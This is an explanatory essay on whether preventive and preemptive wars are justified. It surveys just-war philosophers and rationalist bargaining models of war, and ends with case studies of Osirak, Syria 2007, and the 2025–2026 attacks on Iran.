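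The second of those reasons is about necessity. Allhoff thinks that if she could safely have left, that is enough to explain why her claim failed, whether or not her husband was asleep. If she could not have left, and he would eventually have killed her, it seems cruel to say that she had to wait until he was awake and stronger than her. Allhoff is not sure that her claim should have failed. Supporters of a wider right to strike first have used the same comparison. Harold Koh, for example, used it to defend a looser reading of imminence for drone strikes.

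The comparison is a weaker argument for preventive war than it looks. Norman's husband had attacked her many times and was likely to do so again when he woke. A state in her position has already suffered armed attacks and can claim to be stopping the next one, whereas the neighbour with the bomber factory has never attacked anyone.

In real cases, necessity and imminence nearly always occur together, so Allhoff invents cases in which only one is present. In one, an astronaut called Carl is repairing the outside of a space station, and his colleague Denise is about to cut his tether. If she does, he will drift away and die when his air runs out in two days. Carl has a pistol, and Allhoff thinks he is permitted to shoot her, although his death is not imminent.

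Most people would probably agree, but the example doesn't show that imminence is irrelevant, because the attack is cutting the tether, which Denise is about to do. Allhoff concedes that one could describe the case this way, though he prefers to say that the danger is the death. The difference matters for war. Launching a missile is already an attack, even if the missile takes two days to arrive, and hardly anyone thinks the target must wait for it to land. The dispute is about enemies who have not launched anything.

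Allhoff's example about war comes closer to the real dispute. Young terrorists are training at a remote camp that will close tomorrow, after which they will live quietly in the target country for a decade before they attack. A drone could destroy the camp tonight, and Allhoff stipulates that nothing else will ever stop them. He would allow the strike. Walzer would probably forbid it because, although the trainees intend harm, their attack is a decade away, and in any real case the police would have that time to find them. Allhoff's stipulation rules out that possibility, but no intelligence service could assure a government that none of the trainees will change his mind or get caught in the next ten years.

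A milder version of Allhoff's idea appears in the Model Penal Code, a set of draft criminal laws for American states to adopt. The code requires that force be "immediately necessary", and its drafters explained that this would let someone use force to stop an attacker from going to fetch reinforcements. The reinforcements aren't about to strike, but once they arrive it will be too late. This reasoning is close to Walzer's third condition, and like Walzer, the drafters assume an enemy who is already hostile.

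### Can a state be liable before it decides to attack?

The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan objects that necessity depends only on the defender's situation, not on what the other person has done. In an example that Allhoff repeats, B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A. A is jealous, always carries a gun and shoots faster than B. B is sure that A will kill him on learning of the affair. A knows nothing yet and intends no harm to anyone. Ferzan says B may not kill A, because he has committed no aggression.

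Allhoff first replies that B could move away or ask for police protection. But if B had no other way to survive, Allhoff accepts that B may kill A now, since nobody has to wait to be killed.

This goes against all three theories of self-defence that Allhoff describes. One bases the right to use force on the attacker's malicious intentions, another on the idea that an attacker forfeits his right not to be harmed, and the third on his responsibility for creating an unjust threat. A has no malicious intention, has attacked nobody and has created no threat. Allhoff says he need not choose among the theories because they agree in ordinary cases, but in this case they all seem to contradict his view.

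A government in B's position might forecast that its neighbour will elect an aggressive leader in five years, who will then attack. The neighbour has no such plan today, and its voters may choose someone else. Bombing it now would kill its soldiers for a decision that other people might make later. Even when a state has begun to plan an attack, most of its people had no part in the plan, so the comparison between a state and a single gunman is imperfect.

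Allhoff concedes a good practical reason to keep the imminence requirement, as a "stopgap measure" against people too quick to say that force is necessary. The same argument came up during the 2026 war on Iran. Some commentators suggested relaxing the requirement to let a state act for its "self-preservation". Others replied, according to The Bulwark's *The Iran War Is Not a Just War*, that the requirement is needed because war always brings instability and unpredictable results.

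### Luban's exception for rogue states

The American legal philosopher David Luban developed the practical argument in a 2004 article. He supports the ban on preventive war but rejects Walzer's defence of it, which rests on the rights of states. He argues instead that states need a rule against using force first because such a rule prevents wars. The UN's founders held roughly the same view.

A general permission for preventive war would make war too frequent and too routine, since any two rivals that were arming could each claim a right to attack the other. Governments would also often get the facts wrong, because they would be applying the rule to their own enemies.

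Luban nevertheless makes an exception for rogue states, which he defines as states that are militaristic, hold an ideology that favours violence, have a record of acting on it and are building the capacity to become a serious threat. He thinks an attack by such a state may be so likely that little is gained by waiting until it is imminent. Few states fit the description, so the exception should not lead to the general slide into war he fears.

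Luban (2016) also limits which threats count. In the summary printed with a Russian translation, he excludes threats to a country's interest in a rising standard of living, and threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts. He warns that without such limits the doctrine would justify too many wars. The limits would rule out Bacon's worry about a neighbour who attracts too much trade as a reason to strike first.

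Suppose the neighbour with the bomber factory has invaded two countries in the past ten years and teaches its schoolchildren to admire conquest. Luban might allow a strike on the factory before the first aircraft is finished. Walzer would still forbid it, because the neighbour's preparations are not yet a present danger to anyone in particular.

The exception for rogue states is weak because someone must decide which states are rogues. A government that wants to attack will find a violent episode in its rival's history, as Vattel's rulers could. The exception may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop, since a regime that expects to be called a rogue has good reason to arm quickly and in secret.

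### Doyle's standards and the Buchanan–Keohane scheme

The political scientist Michael Doyle proposed four standards in *Striking First* (2008). Lethality is how much harm the threat would do if nobody stopped it. Likelihood is the chance that the threat will be carried out, judged from the other side's capabilities, intentions and past behaviour. Legitimacy covers the traditional conditions of necessity and proportionality, and whether the government has deliberated properly. Legality covers whether the target has created the threat by breaking the law, and how far the response would itself depart from the law.

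Doyle wants states to take such cases to the Security Council first, but would let them act alone if the Council fails to deal with a threat that meets the standards. He permits what Walzer forbids, a strike on a threat that is still developing, provided it is grave and probable enough. Under his standards, a state secretly building weapons in breach of a treaty would be a more acceptable target than one arming legally. A government that applies the standards has to ask useful questions. But the standards, like Bethlehem's factors for imminence, include no rule for how far strength on one can make up for weakness on another, and the government that wants to strike answers most of the questions itself.

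The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to address that last problem in a 2004 proposal. They would allow preventive force to avert massive violations of basic human rights, but only under a system that holds governments to account before and after they act. Before using force, a state would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation afterwards. If the investigators found that it had misrepresented the threat, it would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If the Council blocked the action, the state could turn to a coalition of democracies, which would apply similar safeguards.

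Under such a system, the governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 would have had to answer for failing to find the weapons. They might have described their intelligence more carefully if they had known this beforehand. The scheme is broader than Walzer's test because the threat need not be present and the attacker need not be the state in danger.

Buchanan and Keohane answer the objection about innocence by comparing the target to a criminal conspiracy. People who plot a crime can lose some of their immunity before they carry it out, and the same may be true of leaders who wrongfully expose others to a terrible risk. The argument applies less well to conscripts who know nothing of the plan. Compensation would also come too late for anyone killed because the evidence was wrong. No state has agreed to such a system, and a powerful state could refuse to pay.

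### Walzer on the strikes on Iran

Walzer has judged the recent attacks on Iran in several interviews. In La Nación's *Es uno de los mayores teóricos sobre las guerras justas del mundo*, he called Israel's June 2025 attack just. He described it as a response to decades in which Iran had made the destruction of Israel a central aim, armed itself heavily, armed Hezbollah and helped Hamas and the Houthis. He condemned the war that the United States and Israel began in late February 2026. He said it was not a war against an immediate threat, given the damage done in June. He also objected that it had no clear end in view and that the attackers had not coordinated it with the resistance inside Iran.

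Walzer's defence of the 2025 attack only partly meets his own test. Iran's declared aim is good evidence of an intent to injure, and its weapons and allied militias are evidence of preparation. But a record going back decades is the kind of evidence Vattel accepted, while Walzer's book requires current and particular signs, and a reason why waiting would have made things much worse. In the *Haaretz* interview he supported a strike on Iran for a different reason, that Iran was taking part in a joint attack on Israel. If that is right, the strike was part of an existing war and does not have to be justified as anticipatory.

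He has been firmer about prevention in general, though not entirely consistent. Ta Nea's *Ενας άδικος πόλεμος* (2026), a Greek newspaper column, quotes him as telling the *Corriere della Sera* that prevention was never a good reason for war, and that both Russia and Donald Trump's America now appeal to it. He added that he would give more space to the difference between preventive and pre-emptive war if he were writing his book today. In *On War*, he told Marcia Kupfer only that preventive war had seemed to most just war theorists "much harder to justify", since a distant threat leaves time for deterrence, diplomacy and alliances.

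In that interview, Walzer was replying to a blogger, known as Elder of Ziyon, who argues that some enemies are committed to endless war and that diplomacy with them wastes time. Walzer answered with the example of the Cold War, when people in the West repeatedly called for a strike on the Soviet Union before it could strike them. He thinks it was smart to wait it out. The example shows that an enemy who looks permanently hostile can change or collapse, which a government planning a preventive war has to assume will not happen. It doesn't prove that waiting is always safe, because nobody could have known at the time that the Cold War would end peacefully.

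## Why do states attack rivals that are growing stronger?

A state may attack a growing rival because it expects to do worse if it waits. It might lose a later war or have to accept peace on the rival's terms. Many governments have had this preventive motive without going to war, so much of the research is about what makes it strong enough to lead to war.

International law does not seem to be the main restraint on states that consider attacking a growing rival. In *Striking First*, Betts (2003) knew of no government that had thought a war strategically necessary but decided against it because it was illegal. His claim is hard to check, because governments may rule out some wars too early to leave a record.

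### Better now than later

In 1987 Levy traced the preventive motivation to leaders who believe that their state is losing military ground to a rival. They fear that the rival may bargain harder, keep adding to its demands and perhaps start a war once it is likely to win. Fighting while they are still likely to win can then seem safer than waiting. The decline need only be relative, so leaders whose army is growing by 5 per cent a year may still have this motive if a neighbour's army is growing by 15 per cent.

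Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 shows why Levy prefers to call prevention a motivation for war rather than a type of war. Egypt had bought Czechoslovak arms the year before, and Israeli leaders feared what it would do with them. Levy suggests that Israel might not have attacked without this fear, but that other conditions were necessary too.

Levy judges whether a state had a preventive motive by what it believed, whether or not the belief was true. Fritz Fischer called a war preventive only if the rival really intended to attack within a few years. That definition helped him argue that Germany's war in 1914 was unprovoked aggression. Levy objects that a motive belongs to the state that acts on it, so the rival's actual plans are irrelevant. Historians usually need private papers to identify the motive, because a government bent on conquest can always claim that it was stopping a rising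 rival.

Levy's narrow definition of preventive war excludes wars fought to protect a state's prestige or to rescue an international order that seems about to break down, though other scholars include them. It also excludes covert action, so a government that secretly wrecks a rival's factory may act on the preventive motivation without starting a preventive war. In *Strategies of Prevention*, a dissertation on how dominant states treat their challengers, Walker broadens the concept to cover a range of choices between war and doing nothing.

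Alliances are the most obvious alternative to war, but Levy suspects that great powers hesitate to rely on them for long. Allies get new governments or change their minds, and an alliance does not stop the rival from growing, whereas an attack might.

### What makes the motive stronger

Levy's 2011 article, *Preventive War*, sets out the conditions under which he expects the preventive motive to be strongest. He offers them as hypotheses and says the field has more hypotheses than well-developed theory.

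The larger the expected shift in power, the more the rival will be able to demand, so a state has more to fear from being overtaken than from a narrowing lead, and more from a permanent shift than from a temporary one. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's gains in relative power to be temporary, and Levy considers this expectation critical to their policy of appeasement. A fast shift is dangerous partly because it leaves little time to rearm, find allies or reach an understanding. Leaders who cannot tell how far a rival will rise may also judge by how fast it is rising.

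Some shifts in power happen suddenly. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian Railway would soon let Russia move far more forces to East Asia. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, because a state that acquires them can become much more dangerous without overtaking any rival in overall power. The prospect of a sudden shift may also tempt a rival to try a limited strike, since destroying one installation can seem enough to prevent it.

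Leaders also consider whether the rival will use its strength against them. A long feud or a disputed province suggests that it will. In 1955 the case for attacking Egypt was stronger because Israeli leaders believed that a second round of war was inevitable and had failed to get arms from France or the United States to match Egypt's purchase.

The motive also depends on the chance of winning now and what the state would lose by fighting. Weaker states seldom start preventive wars against rivals that are pulling further ahead. A state with an enormous lead has little reason to start one either, because the rival is not yet much of a threat. Leaders planning a limited strike must estimate how the rival will respond and how soon it could rebuild. If a raid on a neighbour's bomber factory delays production by only a year, the attacker will soon face the same choice again, and the neighbour will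 now have a grievance.

Levy expects preventive war to be more likely when two great powers dominate than when there are several. With several, a declining state can more easily find allies, and one that exhausts itself in a war may become vulnerable to a third power. The Cold War does not fit this hypothesis easily, since the United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but never did. The damage such a war would probably have caused may explain its restraint.

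### Do states jump through windows?

A window of opportunity is a period in which a state is still strong enough to act against a rising rival. Stephen Van Evera, an American political scientist, distinguishes it from a window of vulnerability, in which a state is becoming easier to attack. The last-window test in law applies only if the other side intends to attack, but a state can see its window of opportunity closing even when its rival has no such intention.

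In a 1984 article, Richard Ned Lebow was sceptical that states attack when such windows of opportunity open. German history offers him some support. Bismarck blocked several military demands for preventive war, and later German leaders rejected it in the crises of 1905, 1909 and 1912. The moment was especially favourable for Germany in 1905, when Russia was losing a war against Japan and facing a revolution at home.

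Levy replies that Lebow's comparison mostly concerns states that enjoyed a favourable balance of power, not states that feared losing one. An advantage gives leaders a reason to hurry only if they expect to lose it. The distinction is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because historians must establish what leaders expected as well as how strong their armies were.

A state whose opportunity to act is shrinking may itself have been rising until recently. The American Interest (2018) describes an ambitious power whose growth peaks before it has achieved its goals. Its leaders see that conditions will only get worse, and risking war may look like their last chance to gain what they have promised.

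Two rivals can both have a preventive motive at the same time. Before the war of 1870, France feared Prussia's rise while Prussia worried about reforms in the French army. In such cases, at least one side has probably misread the trend. The temptation to preempt, however, can be one-sided. In 1973 Israel was strong enough to let its enemies strike first, so it did not have to hurry as they did. Levy disagrees on both points with Van Evera and Jack Snyder, who treated prevention as a motive that only one side can feel and preemption as a temptation that both sides share.

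### Why the rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so a rising state and a declining one should both be able to gain from a deal. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) argues that such a deal can fail because the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep it (the commitment problem). Once that state is stronger, it will have the means and a reason to demand better terms, and no higher authority can stop it.

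Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as the revenue of a disputed province. B is growing stronger, so A would win a war now with probability 0.7 but a war in the second period with probability only 0.3. The winner of a war now takes the revenue in both periods. A war in either period costs A 0.1.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

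If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period B makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. By then A could expect only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so B will leave A 0.2 and keep the rest. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, and A attacks even if B offers it the whole prize in the first period.

B might sincerely prefer an agreement to war. If war also costs B 0.1, B can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting now. An agreement that gave A 0.7 in each period would be worth 1.4 to A and 0.6 to B, so both would prefer it to fighting now. But in the second period B could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, twice the 0.3 it would get under the agreement. B would then threaten war to get better terms, and A can foresee this.

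Small changes in the numbers can reverse A's decision.

| A's chance of winning later | Cost to A of war now | Cost to A of war later | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace, if B offers at least 0.9 today |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace, if B offers at least 0.9 today |

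Raising the cost of war now to 0.3 makes peace possible, as the second row shows. But if a later war would also cost 0.3, A again chooses to fight now, because it would gain nothing from war in the second period and B could then leave it with nothing. High costs in both periods therefore do not by themselves protect a rising state.

In the last row, B has grown less, and A keeps the peace. Fearon points out that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength or hand some of it over. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

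The result also assumes that one war settles both periods. If B could recover from a defeat in time for the second period, A could win only the first period's prize by fighting. A could then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in the first period and 0.2 in the second, a total of 0.8, and B could easily offer more than that to keep the peace. This illustrates Levy's point about rebuilding.

In Fearon's account, A attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, not because it expects B to attack. In the second period of his example, A gives in, so no war takes place then. Fearon applies this to the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have gone on to invade the United States, but it would have had great leverage over a country that depended on oil.

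The two states in the model understand each other perfectly and agree about the odds, and B need not be unusually hostile or greedy. Levy, however, expects leaders to care a good deal about a rival's intentions. The two views are compatible because the model still assumes that B wants more of the prize than it has now. If Britain thought that a stronger United States would demand little that Britain valued, American growth gave Britain little reason to fight.

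The example also assumes that B keeps everything the two states save by avoiding a second war. If B left all of those savings to A, A would get 0.4 in the second period, peace would be worth up to 1.4 to A, and A would not attack. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that fighting breaks out however the states share the savings if power shifts between periods by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is the total they have to divide minus the sum of what each could secure by fighting. Suppose A's later chance of winning falls to 0.1. B could then expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a later war and would accept no less in peace. That leaves A at most 0.2, so peace is worth at most 1.2 to A, and A attacks.

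The same problem can arise when states bargain over territory that is a source of strength. Each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Powell reports Fearon's finding that this need not lead to war if each piece of land changes the military odds only slightly. The weaker side then gives up the land piece by piece. But if the next piece includes a mountain pass that would sharply improve the other side's chances, the weaker side may fight to keep it. This supports Levy's emphasis on thresholds.

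Powell also describes a reason to attack that does not require a shift in power. A state may have to spend heavily on its army every year to deter a rival. If its leaders expect to do so indefinitely, they may prefer one war that could remove the threat.

### When whoever strikes first has the advantage

A state can have reason to preempt even if it is not in long-term decline. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are dividing a prize worth 1. Whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting. A surprise attack is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to either of them, and neither will settle for less. Their demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both.

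They would still do better to share the prize equally. If each is equally likely to strike first, war is worth an average of 0.45 to each, compared with 0.5 from an even split. But either can gain by attacking before the other does. If each side's losses from war were 0.15 instead, a surprise attack would be worth only 0.45, and any split that gave each side at least that much could last.

Powell sees the same mechanism in preemption and prevention. A state that decides not to strike gives its enemy the chance to strike first, and in the example its own chance of winning then drops from 0.6 to 0.4. This loss of power is sudden because it comes from losing the first strike rather than from years of slower growth.

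Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about this advantage, but their states had been at peace with the same weapons shortly before. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

In 1914, Germany's leaders were worried about the army reforms and railway improvements that Russia was due to complete by 1917. German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years after that, but they feared that they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together. In 1912 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had said that he thought war unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

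The Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, nevertheless wanted Russia to mobilise first, because he worried about Britain's reaction and believed Germany's Social Democrats would vote to fund a war only if it looked defensive. A government acting only to preempt an attack would have had less reason to wait.

A deal with Russia would have run into the commitment problem. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength to threaten Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He also doubts that the preventive motive caused the war on its own, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Their fear of the future made them more willing to risk a war, and misjudgements about who would fight then led to one. Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany in 1914 instead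 of buying time, if it was going to be much stronger by 1917.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is an exception to the rule that weaker states do not start preventive wars. Japan could not keep up with the American economy, and it depended on imported oil and other materials that the United States was cutting off. The political scientist Dale Copeland, whom Levy cites, describes the attack as a desperate choice of the lesser evil. Levy adds a psychological explanation, based on experiments suggesting that people who face a near-certain loss will often take even a poor gamble to avoid it.

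In the two-period example, if a weak state A has a 0.2 chance of winning now and none later, war now is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A, so B could prevent it by offering A 0.3 today. Decline alone would not make A attack; B would also have to offer A less than war is worth. For example, the United States was demanding that Japan withdraw from China, and Japanese leaders saw little value in the peace they were offered.

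In 1941 the United States, like Japan, could fear decline, and each could see the other as the expanding power. Levy suggests that Japan may have attacked partly to preserve its dominance in East Asia, while the United States had put pressure on Japan partly to protect its own position in the world.

### How often do such wars happen?

In a 1995 article, Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars in the previous hundred years and found only three. Betts lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Betts thinks preemption is rare because a government can seldom tell whether an enemy's preparations are aggressive or merely cautious.

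He approves of only one of the three wars, Israel's attack in 1967, which he considers right on the evidence Israel had. China, by contrast, feared an American attack that almost certainly would not have come. His main warning is the First World War, because governments that feared being struck first rushed into a catastrophe. That war is on Reiter's list but is also Levy's leading example of the preventive motivation, which shows how badly wars fit into separate categories.

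Preventive wars look much more common than preemptive ones. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". Betts also calls preventive wars common, but he counts the reasons attackers give. Most states that attack without an immediate provocation believe, or at least say, they are preventing something worse. A stricter test of motive would produce a lower number, so Reiter's three cases and Taylor's long list are not really comparable.

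Lists of wars also leave out rivals that nobody attacked. When Britain lost its lead at the end of the nineteenth century, it did not fight the United States, and France did not intervene in 1866 when Prussia and Austria fought for control of Germany. Researchers need such cases to estimate how often a declining state chooses war. Levy warns that even then, the usual measures of power, such as army size and population, miss sudden changes like a new railway or a large arms purchase.

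Preventive wars have a poor record. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and Betts cannot find one that he would call a good example. Israel, Britain and France left the Sinai soon after capturing it in 1956, and the campaign embittered Egypt without removing the long-term threat to Israel. The best candidate Betts can think of is a war that France did not fight in 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland. Even in that case, he thinks overthrowing the Nazis would have left Germany powerful and resentful.

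### Are democracies different?

Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger. He argued that declining authoritarian powers preferred such wars, while declining democracies accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. Their choice depended on whether the challenger was also a democracy.

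Several features of democratic politics could explain the pattern. Voters may think it wrong to attack a country that has done nothing yet. Silverstone (2005), in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, notes that President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators", and that many American scholars and officials of the early Cold War thought their country incapable of starting one. Elected leaders also lose support if they go to war now, but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. They may find it hard even to prepare for war. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, told Parliament that calling for rearmament against Germany would have made an election defeat more certain.

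In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, Levy (2008) argues that it is too strong to say democracies never fight preventive wars. He accepts that they may be more reluctant than other states, but treats this as a hypothesis that needs testing. American attitudes to preventive war have changed over time. Israel was a democracy when it attacked Egypt in 1956, and American leaders used the fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons as their main argument for invading Iraq in 2003.

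Schweller could answer that his claim concerns strong challengers, and that he expects public opinion to restrain governments less when the enemy is weak. Iraq was never going to overtake the United States. Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt is harder for him to dismiss, because Egypt's new arms threatened to change the balance between the two countries. He also counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, which excludes most limited raids. These restrictions make his claim easier to defend, but they leave few cases in which a democracy's behavior could have contradicted it.

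The Rhineland crisis shows how hard it is to tell whether democracy caused a decision not to fight. Britain and France, both democracies, let Hitler's troops stay. Silverstone argues that British leaders feared military action would divide opinion at home and produce an unstable, illegitimate peace. Levy and Norrin Ripsman emphasise the expectation that Germany's advantage would not last. If that expectation was decisive, Britain might also have waited under a dictatorship.

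## Are attacks on weapons programmes preemptive or preventive?

A government that fears a rival's future weapons can bomb the programme producing them instead of starting a general war. Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and on 28 February 2026 they began a much larger war on Iran.

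All four attacks were mainly preventive. The attackers have published no good evidence that Iraq, Syria or Iran was about to attack, and they chiefly feared a nuclear weapon that did not yet exist. Officials have often called such strikes preemptive, but in its formal legal case the United States has relied more on the claim that a war with Iran was already under way.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. It was almost finished but had never run. Israel feared that Iraq would make a bomb from the reactor's fuel, or from plutonium produced inside it. Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council on 12 June that the reactor would have started up by the beginning of September. Two expected deliveries would have given Iraq 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which he said was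 enough for one bomb.

The start-up date mattered because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel claimed that this was its last chance to destroy the reactor safely, and nobody suggested that Iraq would attack in September. The raid is the closest real case to the bombing of the aircraft factory, except that Iraq had joined several wars against Israel and still denied its right to exist.

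Blum claimed self-defence under Article 51. He added that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and complained that it wanted both the rights of a state at war and the protections of peace. The United States made a related argument about Iran in 2026.

Other governments rejected both claims. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), the French ambassador said that Iraq could not have produced plutonium for weapons without radically altering the reactor, which inspectors would have noticed at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material that January. Britain's ambassador, using Webster's words, found no "instant or overwhelming necessity". Uganda's delegate objected that Israel had planned and rehearsed the raid for months, but this is a weak point because any air raid needs planning. He was more persuasive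 when he argued that the supposed state of war could not justify everything a state chose to do.

Several delegates at the UN Security Council worried about the precedent. Ireland's delegate said Israel was openly claiming a right to do the same again. Yemen's delegate called this the "Begin doctrine", after Israel's prime minister, and warned that Israel might next bomb a textile factory and call it self-defence. The Philippine delegate would have condemned the raid even if Iraq had designed the reactor for bombs, because Israel could have asked international bodies to investigate.

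On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter, declared that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but imposed no sanctions.

The United States voted in favour, but American officials gave different reasons. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes one of them, that a state's military capacity to destroy another is not enough to justify defensive force. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, told the Council only that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means. Her reason is closer to Oakley's view than to Britain's because it leaves open whether Israel could have bombed the reactor if diplomacy had failed.

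### Syria, 2007

Israel bombed a building in the eastern Syrian desert on 6 September 2007. American officials said in April 2008 that it had been a reactor, built with North Korean help and nearly ready to run. They had only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for separating plutonium from the fuel. President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb the building, partly for that reason. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that it was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

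Israel gave no legal justification for the raid and did not publicly admit it until March 2018. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace, but denied having a reactor and cleared away the ruins. The Security Council did nothing, and hardly any government except North Korea's condemned the bombing. However, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticised Israel for bombing the site before his inspectors could see it, and the United States for not sharing its intelligence sooner.

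The near silence may have had more to do with Syria's circumstances than with the law. Syria's neighbours distrusted it, and its government did not want anyone to ask what the building was for. Iraq, by contrast, had been able to show the Council a declared reactor and a good inspection record.

### Iran, June 2025

Iran had progressed much further than Iraq or Syria. It could enrich uranium itself, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, short of the roughly 90 per cent a bomb needs. N+'s *OIEA Desconoce el Paradero de 400 Kilos de Uranio Enriquecido en Irán* says this amount is enough for around ten bombs. But having the material did not mean Iran had decided to use it, and in March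 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Its military called the attack preemptive and said Iran was approaching the point of no return. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within a year or even a few months. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment sites at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex in Isfahan. Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* calls these the first American strikes of their kind on Iranian territory. A ceasefire followed two days later.

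In a letter to the Security Council on 27 June, the United States said it had acted in the collective self-defence of Israel. Its lawyers later explained that Israel was already in an armed conflict with Iran, which had fired missiles and drones at it in April and October 2024. Iraq had made no comparable attacks on Israel before the Osirak raid, so the US argument is stronger than Blum's.

This argument still has a gap. Iran had described both barrages as replies to Israeli attacks, and more than seven months had passed since Israel struck back in October 2024. As in the Soleimani case, earlier attacks could justify new force only if that force was necessary to stop further attacks. Bombing missile launchers might stop another barrage, but bombing an enrichment plant would do so only if Iran would one day have put nuclear warheads on its missiles. The strikes on enrichment plants were therefore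 preventive, even if the rest of the campaign was not.

The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. But in July the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia, India and Brazil, condemned the strikes as a violation of international law. The Security Council held emergency meetings, but the United States could veto any resolution condemning its own attack or Israel's.

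### The war of February 2026

The United States had wider aims in the second war. It set out to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, as well as to keep Iran from ever having a nuclear weapon. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Yet the nuclear programme was less advanced than it had been the previous June, when President Trump claimed to have "obliterated" it. Shortly before the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium but was trying to reach the point where it could.

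According to the Mail & Guardian, Israeli and American officials described the operation as pre-emptive and the missile and nuclear threats as imminent, but gave no detailed public evidence. They also gave several other reasons. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), which defends the war as lawful, quotes an editor at *The Economist* who counted five. Two of these, changing the regime and settling scores dating back to the 1979 hostage crisis, are not purposes of self-defence.

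The United States made its formal case in a letter to the Security Council on 10 March. Lawfare reports that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, called the attacks "necessary and proportionate" acts of self-defence and placed them within an existing international armed conflict. He referred to the imminence of the Iranian threat, but said that any judgement of it had to take account of decades of Iranian misconduct. This is elongated imminence, because it uses Iran's whole record in place of evidence of a coming attack.

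Finucane, who once helped to draft such letters, rejects nearly every part of it. He first objects that the administration confused the law on how states fight once a war exists with the law on whether they may resort to force at all. He points out that Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but this did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

Finucane also denies that fighting between the United States and Iran was still going on in February. In June 2025 the American defence secretary had announced a ceasefire and "the end of the 12-day war". Most of the later violence the administration cited came from groups such as Hamas and the Houthis, and Finucane says the letter does not explain why their attacks count legally as Iran's. He adds that any right of self-defence the United States had over the 1979 hostage-taking expired long ago.

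Finucane cites members of Congress who had seen the intelligence and said it showed no imminent threat. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center wrote the same in his resignation letter of 17 March. Finucane's fundamental objection is that the attack was unnecessary. He notes that Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week. Oman's foreign minister had said hours before the attack that a peace deal was within reach. The attackers reportedly chose the date because they had a chance to kill Khamenei, which is different from a last chance to stop an attack.

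### "An ongoing conflict"

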